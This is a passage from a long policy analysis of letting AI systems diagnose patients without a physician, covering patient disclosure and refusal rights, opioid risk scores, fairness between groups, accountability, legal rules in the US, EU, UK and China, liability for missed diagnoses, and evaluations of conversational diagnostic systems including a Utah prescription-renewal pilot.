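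In a machine-only role, no clinician makes that adjustment. The clinic can instead consult patients when it sets the cut-off, and it can offer an examination to anyone who wants one despite a negative result. The first woman would then get her biopsy without a physician having to review everyone else's case. A model that never misdiagnosed cancer would remove the choice between the two errors, but people would still have to decide which abnormalities to call disease and what treatment should achieve. They can make many of those decisions in advance.

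### Telling patients and letting them refuse

Many ethicists think clinicians have a duty to tell patients when they use machine learning. Hatherley disagrees and answers four arguments for that duty:

- Patients should know about risks such as bias, poor performance in new settings and deliberate tampering with the input. Hatherley replies that tampering is easy to detect and more likely to serve insurance fraud. Hospitals should fix or withdraw an unsafe system instead of asking patients to accept it, and nobody requires doctors to disclose their own unconscious biases.
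- Patients cannot refuse software they don't know about. He replies that a right to refuse any use of machine learning is too broad, and would become impractical once ordinary X-ray and MRI machines relied on it.
- Patients might withhold consent if they knew. He replies that preferences alone cannot determine what doctors must disclose. In a homophobic society many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but she would have no duty to tell them she was gay.
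- Hidden values and unexplained results interfere with shared decisions. He replies that disclosure does not solve this, because the doctor still cannot explain the result.

He also warns that disclosure could protect hospitals more than patients. A hospital that has warned everybody about its software may claim to have done its duty, even if it should never have used the software.

His case is persuasive for the systems he discusses, which only advise a clinician. He cites the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, who compares such advice to a doctor's vague memory of a medical school lecture. Doctors do not list every such influence on their thinking. But in a machine-only role, the model replaces the person who would have read the scan. A patient who hears that her scan was normal will reasonably assume that somebody looked at it. If nobody did, she needs to know that to decide whether to ask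 for another opinion, and a sentence in the result letter would be enough to inform her.

This duty would hold even if the model were perfect, because patients are owed honesty whether or not the result is right. Current professional habits are a poor guide to what honesty requires. Klincewicz and Frank cite a 1961 study that found the vast majority of physicians routinely withheld cancer diagnoses from patients.

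The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm propose that patients should be able to refuse diagnosis by AI. The weak version of this right covers diagnoses made entirely by a machine, and the strong version covers any use of a machine in diagnosis. Ploug and Holm base the right partly on reasonable fears about the future, such as a few companies monopolizing diagnosis. Hatherley objects that this reasoning would let patients refuse anything that raised a reasonable social concern, including the way insurers manage care. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) accepts the right but rejects basing it on such fears, because clinics would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. A weak right that patients can use without giving reasons avoids both objections.

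A right to contest a diagnosis applies once the patient has a result. *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2020) proposes that patients be able to challenge the use of their data, possible bias, the system's accuracy, and the division of work between the system and the staff. It lists 13 kinds of information that a challenge may require. Clinics would have to tell every patient that AI had contributed to the diagnosis, but would not have to give every patient the rest of the information. *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (Ploug and Holm, 2022) adds a right to a second opinion, which does not have to come from a physician.

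| Right | What a clinic would have to provide |
|---|---|
| To refuse any use of machine learning | Equipment and staff that work without it, even for routine scans |
| To refuse a machine-only diagnosis | A physician who can take the case within a reasonable time |
| To contest a result | Information on the data used, training, bias tests, accuracy, main reasons, alternatives, what would reopen the case, and who is responsible |
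| To a second opinion | Another reader, another test or an independent system |

Much of the information a patient would need to challenge an IDx-DR result would fit on one page, including the type of photograph used, the results of the 2018 trial and a warning that the software looks for no other disease. The main reasons for an individual result would be harder to provide, because the model is opaque. The clinic would also need someone with the authority to change a result, because otherwise a patient could show that her diagnosis was wrong and still not get it corrected.

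The weak right to refuse would add fairly little work where physicians are plentiful. If 2% of 10,000 patients refused the software, a physician would have to read 200 sets of photographs. Where there is no physician, the same right may only let patients choose between the software and a long journey. The right to refuse even a perfect model does not include a right to stop others from using it. The right to refuse is therefore a reason not to make machine-only roles compulsory, but it does not support a domain limit.

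A 2025 commentary led by Ploug, announced in the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination*, calls for patients to have rights to an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, and to a second opinion. It also calls for a right to refuse diagnosis or screening based on publicly available data about them. Holm (2024) includes a right to "human only" care.

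### Being believed

*Automated opioid risk scores* (Pozzi, 2023) examines software that American doctors and pharmacists use to estimate whether a patient will misuse opioid painkillers. The leading product is Bamboo Health's NarxCare. Its exact workings are secret, but critics report that such scores are based partly on how far patients travel for care, how many prescribers they have, how they pay and whether they have a history of sexual abuse. People in rural areas travel further, people with complicated illnesses see more doctors, and women are more likely to report such abuse, so all of them can receive a higher score for reasons unrelated to addiction.

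Pozzi retells a journalist's account of Kathryn, who took opioids for severe pain from endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it. A hospital treated her pain but sent her home a few days later, still unwell and without an explanation. Her gynaecologist also stopped treating her. She eventually learned that she had a high risk score, which she thought came from strong medicine for her sick pets. Knowing this did not help her, because she could find no way to clear her record.

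The company says the scores should aid medical decisions, not replace them. But physicians who prescribe opioids to a patient with a high score risk being labelled overprescribers and could lose their licences. In interviews that Pozzi cites, one doctor described keeping the score secret from patients as far as possible. Another described refusing to prescribe after confronting patients who seemed to be lying.

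A wrongly high opioid score is harder to correct than an ordinary false positive. If a blood test wrongly suggests diabetes, the patient can say that she has no symptoms, and the doctor can repeat the test. If an opioid score wrongly suggests addiction, the doctor may take the patient's denial as further evidence of addiction, and so dismiss testimony that could have shown the score was wrong.

Pozzi calls this a hermeneutical injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for the wrong people suffer when shared concepts do not let them understand or communicate their own experience. Fricker's example is postpartum depression before medicine recognized it, when women blamed themselves for failing as mothers. Pozzi argues that the software creates a similar problem by changing what a high risk of addiction means. Doctors understand addiction as a medical condition, but the score may reflect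 distance from a pharmacy, and neither doctor nor patient can correct it. The software also counts as effective if doctors write fewer prescriptions, whether or not patients are better off.

One journalist's account cannot show how often this happens, and much of Kathryn's trouble arose because the score wrongly flagged her. But a doctor can wrong a patient even when the score is correct. Someone at high risk of addiction may also be in severe pain, and a doctor who refuses to hear about it treats her badly. More accurate scores would reduce the number of patients whom doctors wrongly disbelieve, but would not ensure that doctors listen to their patients.

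Still, Kathryn's case only weakly supports a rule that physicians must make the decision, because physicians did make it. She needed someone willing to listen and able to set the score aside. Having such a person matters most when the patient's account is a large part of the evidence, as it is for chest pain. Reading a retinal photograph depends much less on what the patient says, although a clinic must still listen to a patient who reports blurred sight.

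### Fairness between groups

An average can hide poor results for a small group. Hatherley notes that many medical models work significantly better for white patients than for others. Ploug and Holm cite a widely used algorithm that had a racial bias. Correcting the bias would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

In this invented example, 1,000 people have a disease, and 100 of them belong to a minority that was rare in the model's training data. Everyone the model flags sees a specialist.

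| Cases found | Majority (900 people) | Minority (100 people) | Everyone (1,000 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model | 828 (92%) | 62 (62%) | 890 (89%) |
| By an updated model | 855 (95%) | 50 (50%) | 905 (90.5%) |
| By ordinary care alone | 630 (70%) | 20 (20%) | 650 (65%) |

The first model has 89% sensitivity overall but misses 38% of the minority's cases. The update raises the average but misses even more of the minority's cases. A hospital that checked only the average would install the update and believe it had improved care.

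A ban on the first model would treat both groups alike but would hurt the minority too. Only 20 of its 100 cases would be diagnosed instead of 62, because few of its members can see a physician. The gap between the two groups' diagnosis rates would also grow from 30 percentage points to 50. If ordinary care found 80 of the minority's cases, replacing it with the model would leave 18 more cases undiagnosed, and a limit for that group would protect those patients. Whether a limit is fair therefore depends on what care each group would get without the model.

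Some people fear that poor patients will get software while rich ones keep their doctors. That is a reason to demand better models and more doctors, but withholding the software until then would leave some poor patients with neither. If a clinic uses a model whose negative results are less reliable for a minority, it still owes those patients a warning and an effort to improve the model. Unequal accuracy can justify only a provisional limit on the software, because a perfect model would be equally accurate for everyone. If the model were perfect, patients who went undiagnosed because of a limit would have an even stronger complaint.

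### Answering for an error

A physician who misses a cancer can explain what she saw, apologize and change how she works. Critics of machine-only roles say nobody can do this when a model misses one, because no physician examined the case, the developers did not choose that result, and a program cannot be held accountable. Klincewicz and Frank expect a similar problem even when a doctor is involved. They argue that patients' trust depends on the doctor being able to explain the model's part in the diagnosis and accept final responsibility. People who cannot fulfil an obligation are eventually released from it, so if doctors can no longer explain diagnoses, someone else will have to answer for the mistakes.

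People often answer for harms they did not personally cause. If a hospital gives a patient contaminated blood, it owes her an explanation and help even though nobody at the bedside could have detected the contamination. A hospital that lets a machine diagnose patients without a physician can accept responsibility for the machine's errors in the same way, before the first patient is tested. Under Ploug and Holm's proposal, patients would have a right to know who holds that responsibility.

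This acceptance means nothing unless named people have the power to act on it. Somebody at the hospital must investigate errors, tell the affected patients, look for others with the same problem, and have the authority to suspend the model. The developer must supply the information needed for an investigation and repair the fault. Who pays compensation is a legal question.

The patient would still have no individual who judged her case and could explain what went wrong. That is a real loss, but a smaller one in screening, where a woman whose mammogram two radiologists misread may never meet either of them. Having no individual to blame can also be better than blaming whoever was closest to the decision. Pozzi points out that doctors who use opioid scores formally have the final word but have little real influence over how the decision is made. This objection cannot support a categorical limit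 by itself, because a perfect model would make no errors for anyone to answer for.

### When patients want a person

Patients often say they want humans to stay involved in their care. Gerdes cites studies from 2021 and 2023 in which people asked for AI in health care to be explainable, with human oversight and accountability. Klincewicz and Frank cite an experiment in which patients trusted a physician's recommendation more than a computer's and were more likely to follow it. But Bjerring and Busch acknowledge that some people with cancer want a much smaller part in decisions than others.

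Patients' answers to such questions depend on the wording. Someone who is asked whether a physician should check her diagnosis has no reason to say no if the question includes no drawback. She might answer differently if the choice were between a software result today and a physician's reading in four months. Her answer to a question about "AI in diagnosis" also doesn't show her view of a machine-only role unless she is told that no physician will look at her case. Even a clear majority for physician review would not justify imposing it on people who prefer the faster result, although that majority would be a good reason to offer a choice.

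The best candidate for an absolute rule is that nobody should begin life-altering treatment for a serious illness before discussing it with a clinician who knows the case. Even with a perfect diagnosis, the patient has to weigh survival against what the treatment will do to her life. If they had a fatal disease, many people would also want to hear it from someone who can answer their questions and stay with them. The rule would need an exception for emergencies such as heart attacks, when patients should not have to wait for a conversation. It would still allow software to find the disease and arrange the appointment.

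## Checking what the law allows and who is liable

A hospital may find the evidence for a machine-only role convincing and still be unable to adopt it legally. Four legal questions arise, and different laws answer them:

1. May the company sell the product for this role?
2. May the product fill the role without a licensed professional?
3. Must the clinic tell patients about it, or offer them a person instead?
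4. Who pays if a patient comes to harm?

Whether diagnostic software may be sold, whether it may practise medicine, and who is liable for its errors are separate legal questions. The FDA's authorization allowed IDx to sell IDx-DR, but it is not a licence to practise medicine, which only the states grant. It also does not determine who compensates a patient whose retinopathy the software misses.

### When American software needs the FDA's permission

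In December 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that change. The FDA issued this final guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a new version on 29 January. Guidance does not bind anyone, although the statute behind it does. The FDA lists four conditions that software must meet to escape regulation as a device:

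- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or advises a health care professional, not a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

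Software that reads images fails the first condition, so IDx-DR and Transpara are devices even if a physician can easily check their results. A chatbot that advises patients fails the third condition. The independent-review test therefore matters mainly for software that uses a patient's records to advise professionals, for example by listing possible diagnoses.

A company can pass the test without making its model's inner workings understandable. The FDA recommends providing a plain-language summary of the method, which may be machine learning, a description of the data, and the results of validation studies. The professional can then judge whether the model was tested on patients like hers. This resembles Durán and Jongsma's view that a record of reliability can justify trusting a result. The FDA also wants the software to point out gaps in the patient's own data, such as a missing test.

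Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the test because a professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart disease from blood pressure and smoking history may escape FDA oversight, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours does not. The FDA cites automation bias, which includes failing to act when software gives no prompt. According to the National Law Review, the FDA previously treated urgency mainly as a reason that software failed the third condition. Urgency fits better under the fourth, because a professional in a hurry may not have time to check the output.

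The FDA makes a more questionable exception for software that offers only one recommendation. Such software would normally fail the third condition, but the agency does not intend to enforce its requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate. A program may therefore name a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. But the program itself estimates how probable they are, and a physician who sees only one diagnosis has less reason to consider another.

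The test also depends on what the company intends and provides, not on how professionals use the product, so a product could pass and still make most of the decisions on a busy ward.

A product that fails the test may still be allowed a machine-only role. The FDA regulates such a product as a device and has already authorized IDx-DR to work without a specialist. The guidance defines which software the agency oversees and does not reserve any diagnosis for physicians.

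### Licences and state laws on AI

American states restrict who may practise medicine. New York's Education Law, for example, defines the practice as diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for any human disease or condition, and allows only a licensed or otherwise authorized person to do it. A program cannot hold a licence. A company that offered diagnoses without a physician could face a charge of unlicensed practice, although it is unclear who would count as making the diagnosis under a law written for people.

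IDx-DR avoids much of this difficulty because a physician orders the test and the result leads only to a referral or another test. That order matters legally even if the physician never looks at the photographs. A system that diagnoses a disease and starts treatment would be much harder to fit into this arrangement, which is one reason for Utah's pilots and for proposals to license AI itself.

Some states now have rules specifically for AI. In Texas, Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they act within their licence and review the records it creates. They must also tell patients that they use it. The review duty applies to records, so a physician who reads a printout marked "negative" has arguably met it without examining the photographs behind the result. If Texas wants physicians to catch the model's mistakes, the law should specify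 what they must examine and require them to do so before the result takes effect.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, prohibits AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapeutic conversations with clients. A licensed professional must approve any treatment plan AI drafts, but therapists may still use AI for administrative work. The act covers psychotherapy and does not restrict software that reads retinal photographs or mammograms.

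### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, including AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. One is human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires companies to design these systems so that people can monitor them, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The people overseeing a system must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The oversight measures should match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

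Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to approve each medical result. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, it normally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Since lawmakers did not extend that rule to medical devices, a hospital could reasonably argue that a trained person who monitors the results and can suspend the model provides enough oversight.

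The counterargument is that the overseer must be able to override the output "in any particular situation". If nobody looks at the mammograms a model clears, the overseer has no reason to override any of them, so the power to do so is of little use. The article does not make clear how much oversight a machine-only role needs. Official guidance would help hospitals, especially if it included examples in which no physician sees the case.

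*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a journal article, argues that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The evidence on physician review supports this criticism, because warning a radiologist about automation bias does not give her more time or another image to compare.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, delayed the start date for such products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Companies must still comply with Europe's existing rules on medical devices.

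If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the new date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. ChestLink, which received its European certificate in 2022, could benefit from this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, which may affect some public hospitals. The exemption spares companies from recertifying old products, but it also gives them a reason to delay major improvements.

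Lawmakers considered treating medical devices more leniently. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that device makers wanted all their AI duties to come through the existing device laws, but that only industrial AI was exempted. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, a separate Commission proposal of 16 December 2025 would greatly reduce how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. The July amendment allows the Commission to limit particular duties where a product law already gives equal protection. A hospital planning for 2028 should therefore check the law again before then.

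### Decisions made solely by a machine

Article 22 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) already gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision to tell a patient that he needs no eye examination for a year probably has such an effect, because he may lose sight if it is wrong. A slight change to his place in a queue may not be significant enough.

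The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Decisions based on health data are allowed only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and the clinic must protect the patient's rights in both cases. A patient who has consented can still contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a person to intervene.

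Consent has to be voluntary, so a clinic that relies on it needs another way to examine patients who refuse. In practice, this gives patients much the same right to refuse a machine-only diagnosis as the one Ploug and Holm propose.

*Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) explains that lawyers have disagreed about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people must invoke. If it is a right, a clinic could use the software until somebody objects. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice treated it as a prohibition in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, so a clinic has to qualify for an exception before using the software.

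The court also held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning might apply to a diagnostic score that physicians almost always follow. In *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the lawyer Thomas Helbing similarly writes that a purely formal confirmation is not enough, and that the person must actually intervene with real authority to decide. A hospital that pays a physician to sign 200 results an hour may therefore be paying for review without getting its legal benefit.

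The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that are looser for many kinds of data but not for health data. *Article 22B Restrictions on automated decision-making* still requires explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a basis in law or a contract, before a machine alone makes a significant decision using health data. A hospital that lets DERM discharge patients without a dermatologist should be able to explain which condition it meets, or why the decision is not solely automated.

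In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 govern the sale of medical software, and the EU's AI Act doesn't apply. British law reserves the title of registered doctor and some acts, such as prescribing many medicines, for qualified professionals. It doesn't generally reserve diagnosis, so licensing law is less of an obstacle to a machine-only role than it would be in New York.

### A Chinese ban and a professional policy

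China has one of the clearest legal limits on AI in diagnosis. In 2022, its National Health Commission and National Administration of Traditional Chinese Medicine issued trial rules for supervising online diagnosis and treatment. Physicians must verify their identity before they see a patient online, and neither other people nor AI software may impersonate or replace them. The rules also prohibit AI from automatically generating prescriptions.

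This limit is categorical in form, because it applies no matter how accurate the AI is. But it covers only online care. Its placement beside the identity check suggests that it is partly meant to ensure that patients who think they are consulting a physician really are. Clear disclosure could achieve that aim without a ban. If officials also believe that AI diagnoses are unsafe, evidence could eventually show otherwise, so the limit would be better written as provisional. The word "trial" in the title leaves room for such a change.

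The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, replaced its 2019 AI policy in October 2025. The new policy has no legal force, although a court might consult it when deciding how a reasonable doctor would act. WMA (2025) requires a licensed physician to review and keep final authority over "all AI outputs before they shape clinical care". Taken literally, that would prevent IDx-DR from clearing a patient without a physician's review, since a negative result shapes the patient's care.

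Yet the preamble allows AI to work independently in specific, well-defined tasks, provided that humans remain accountable. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and doctors could cite the policy both for and against exempting screening tests from physician review. A national association that wants to use the policy should decide whether to make that exception.

The WMA takes a more cautious position on patients than on physicians. It says patients should be able to refuse AI and ask for a human-only assessment "where feasible", a qualification that allows for clinics with no physician available. It also says patients should be able to dispute AI recommendations and seek redress.

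### One missed diagnosis

Suppose a man with diabetes has his retinas photographed. The software finds no more than mild disease, and the hospital sends him a letter telling him to return in a year. Eight months later, he loses most of the sight in one eye, and a specialist finds that the original photographs showed advanced retinopathy. In one version of the case, an ophthalmologist employed by the hospital had checked the photographs and agreed with the software before the letter went out. In the other, no physician had checked them. The law differs in detail between countries and American states, but the main claims the man could bring are similar.

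To win a negligence claim against a physician, the man must show that the physician fell below the standard of a reasonable colleague and that this caused his injury. If an ophthalmologist had reviewed his photographs, the court would ask whether a reasonable ophthalmologist would have seen the disease in them. The software's negative result would be a weak excuse, since her job was to check it. Overruling a correct warning would also be risky, because his lawyer could use that warning against her. A cautious physician therefore has a legal reason to accept every positive result, even when she thinks it is wrong, and unnecessary referrals may rise.

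In the machine-only version, no physician misread the photographs. The family doctor who ordered the test might still be negligent if she used it for a patient with blurred vision, whom the 2018 trial would have excluded. If she used it properly, the man probably has no good claim against her.

The patient must prove causation in either version. Suppose prompt treatment would have saved the sight of 40 in 100 patients like him. Many courts would reject his claim because he would probably have lost his sight even with prompt treatment, though some American states compensate patients for the lost chance itself.

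The hospital usually has to pay for negligence by its employees, even if its managers did nothing wrong. With physician review, the man can claim from the hospital if the ophthalmologist was negligent. In the machine-only version, he would generally have to prove that the hospital itself was careless, because software is not an employee. For example, the hospital might have used an untested camera, treated unreadable photographs as normal or ignored reports of earlier misses.

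A careful hospital could therefore owe him nothing for a machine's mistake, even though it would have had to pay if its ophthalmologist had negligently made the same mistake. Replacing the physician might then lower the hospital's legal costs without making patients safer. A hospital can avoid this unfairness by agreeing in advance to compensate patients for the software's errors on the same terms as for errors by its staff.

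In a product liability claim against the manufacturer, the man has to show that the product was defective, and a single miss does not prove that. A program with a published sensitivity of 87% works as described when it misses 13 in 100 cases of the disease. His claim is stronger than most because the software rarely misses advanced disease, so missing it in clear photographs suggests that something went wrong.

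A product liability claim against the manufacturer is uncertain under American law, partly because courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. If a physician reviews the result, the manufacturer can also argue that it properly warned the physician, who was responsible for protecting the patient. That argument is much weaker when no physician reviews the result. FDA approval can also block some claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred many state-law claims against devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding review. IDx-DR went through a different FDA review, and how much protection that gives is less settled.

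The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, is more favourable to patients. It expressly treats software as a product and does not require proof that the manufacturer was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date. Older products remain under rules from 1985.

Under the directive, courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, as long as the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. This shifts some of the burden of an opaque model from the patient to the company that sells it. The patient still has to show some harm and give the court reason to suspect the product.

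Physician review does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient under these rules. If a defect and a physician's mistake together caused the harm, the patient can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which may then seek a contribution from the hospital. A hospital that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer. It should therefore get legal advice before retraining a model on its own patients' data.

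### Developers or doctors

In October 2026, the question of who is responsible became part of the debate over the FDA's two-axis framework. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association has also called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation.

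Providers would benefit from this outcome, but they are right that a developer is better able to test a model than a physician who sees one result at a time. The developer also earns money from each sale and can include the cost of insurance in the price.

The developer does not control how a clinic uses the software. A clinic that tells patients with unreadable photographs that their eyes are healthy should itself be liable for any resulting harm. A developer that had to pay for every misuse might stop selling to clinics with few staff, whose patients may have nowhere else to go.

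The FDA can require developers to test and monitor their products, but courts mostly decide who owes compensation, usually under state law. A rule that made developers responsible for performance would not necessarily stop a patient from suing his doctor.

The World Medical Association wants physicians to keep final responsibility for diagnosis but also wants legal liability to reflect each party's role. The second principle is more useful here. A developer should be liable for how the model performs under the stated conditions, and a hospital for choosing the model and using it only under those conditions. A physician should be liable for errors she had a realistic chance of catching, and in a machine-only role there may be no such errors.

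### Which limits have a reason behind them

Some legal limits exist because lawmakers or regulators considered automation and objected to a particular danger. Others reserve diagnosis for people because machines couldn't diagnose when the rules were written. The table separates these two kinds of limit.

| Rule | Reason for it | Could better accuracy remove the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA oversight of urgent decision support | A hurried professional cannot check the output | No, but the FDA can authorize the product as a device |
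| Article 22 on automated decisions | People should not be at the mercy of a machine's decision | No, but explicit consent can, with safeguards |
| Illinois limits on AI therapy | The state wants qualified professionals to provide therapy | Not as written, although the reason may weaken |
| Chinese ban on replacing online physicians | The verified physician should provide the care in person | Not as written |
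| New York medical licensing | Unqualified people should not practise medicine | Not as written; the rule assumes a human diagnostician |
| American rules on mammogram reports | A qualified physician should interpret each image | Not as written; the rule assumes a human reader |

The American mammography rules require each report to name the physician who interpreted the images. When the FDA wrote them in the 1990s, it was concerned about badly trained readers and poor equipment, and no software could read the images alone. The German requirement for two independent radiologists, which limited what the PRAIM study could test, was also written for human readers. A hospital must obey such rules but should not cite them as evidence that patients are safer with a physician.

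An inherited rule may still serve a good purpose. Licensing lets a board check a doctor's competence before she treats anyone and discipline her afterwards. Testing a model can replace some of the competence check, but discipline requires an accountable person or organization. Before lawmakers exempt software from a licensing rule, they should ask what each part of the rule protects and who would provide that protection instead.

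In Britain, Parliament left diagnosis largely open to unlicensed people long before software could discharge a patient with a suspicious mole. That makes machine-only diagnosis easier to introduce there, but it does not mean that Parliament considered the risks and accepted them.

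## Judging systems that question patients, diagnose and prescribe

A conversational system asks a patient about her symptoms, suggests what is wrong and may recommend or prescribe a treatment. Most use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to reply in ordinary language. Conversational systems are harder to judge than retinal software because developers specify much less of their behavior in advance.

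IDx-DR always receives the same kind of photograph and looks for one disease, so investigators can measure how often it is right. A chatbot is harder to test because patients can type anything into it. If a patient reports chest pain, the cause could be her heart, lungs or esophagus, a strained muscle or a panic attack, and a system that rarely misses a heart attack may still miss a tear in the aorta. The system's sensitivity differs for each disease, and nobody can collect enough cases of every disease to measure them all. It may also answer a question correctly one time and incorrectly the next.

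The system also decides what to ask and when to stop, which can hide its errors. Suppose it never asks a man with chest pain whether the pain spreads to his back. A physician who reads the transcript sees symptoms that fit heartburn and agrees with the diagnosis. To find the mistake, she would have to notice the missing question and ask it herself, or learn later what he really had.

### Written cases, actors and real patients

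Written cases are the easiest test to run, and models score very well on them. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an exercise in which the diagnostician has to request each finding and test. Microsoft's system solved up to 85.5% of them, while 21 experienced physicians averaged 20% on the cases they tried. The physicians could not look anything up or ask a colleague. More importantly, the journal publishes cases because they are unusual, so a system that always favored rare diagnoses could do well on them but lead to many needless tests in a clinic. No real patient depended on the answers, so the score is not evidence that the system could safely work without a physician.

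Using actors as patients makes the test more realistic because the system has to hold a conversation. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu and colleagues asked trained actors to consult either Google's AMIE or one of 20 primary care physicians by text, in 159 scenarios. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians', and specialists rated its consultations higher on 30 of 32 measures. But physicians rarely diagnose strangers by text, and actors know their symptoms and describe them reliably.

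Untrained people give less reliable information. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Language models given the scenarios directly named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but the gap shows how much a system's accuracy can depend on what the patient thinks to mention.

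Fewer results come from real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI in an ambulatory primary care clinic*, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) had 100 adults chat with AMIE before an urgent care appointment. A supervisor watched every chat live and never had to stop one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Blinded reviewers found its lists about as good as those of the clinicians who then saw the patients, but judged the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. A hundred patients are too few to reveal rare but deadly mistakes.

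*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a much larger study, compared 39,849 visits at 15 Kenyan clinics, where some clinicians had a program that read their notes and warned of possible errors. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to physicians who rated a sample of the visits. Slightly fewer of their patients later said they felt no better (3.8% versus 4.3%), but this difference could be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the program used, helped run the study. Clinicians still questioned the patients and made every decision, so the results are evidence only for software that assists clinicians.

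The company Doctronic has used a comparison with clinicians to support a more independent role for its system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes the company's account of 500 urgent-care video or phone consultations. The system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Treatment plans can match more often than diagnoses because many minor illnesses call for the same treatment, so the 99.2% figure is weak evidence about cases where the right diagnosis would change the plan. Experts who reviewed the mismatched diagnoses preferred the system's in 36.1% of them. The company's founders helped write the study. It concerned diagnosis in urgent care, but the role Doctronic obtained in Utah was renewing prescriptions.

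### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular rules for a company to see how the company's AI performs. The office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026.

Under the agreement, the patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that records which medicines pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health. If her answers fit the guidelines, it sends her pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician, whom the patient or the pharmacist can also request. The system may not start a medicine, change a treatment or renew a controlled drug. This task is much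 narrower than diagnosis, because a clinician has already decided what the patient has and what she should take.

Physicians review fewer decisions over time, in three stages. For the first 250 patients, they check every decision before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every decision after it goes to the pharmacy. After that, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Only the first stage is physician review in the full sense, because in the second a patient may have taken the medicine before anyone looks at her case.

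The agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no required scores. Either side may end the pilot at any time and for any reason. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second stage can begin, but does not define that standard. The regulator can therefore stop the pilot quickly but is never required to do so.

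The department wrote that letter on 21 April 2026, a day after the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had asked it to suspend the pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was running. It argued that each renewal requires a fresh judgement about doses, side effects and whether the medicine still works, and that patients who go without one can spend years on the wrong treatment. The department refused because physicians were still approving every renewal. That addressed the board's immediate concern but not its objection to the later stages. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made the same objection in May, warning about a move from continuous to occasional human review.

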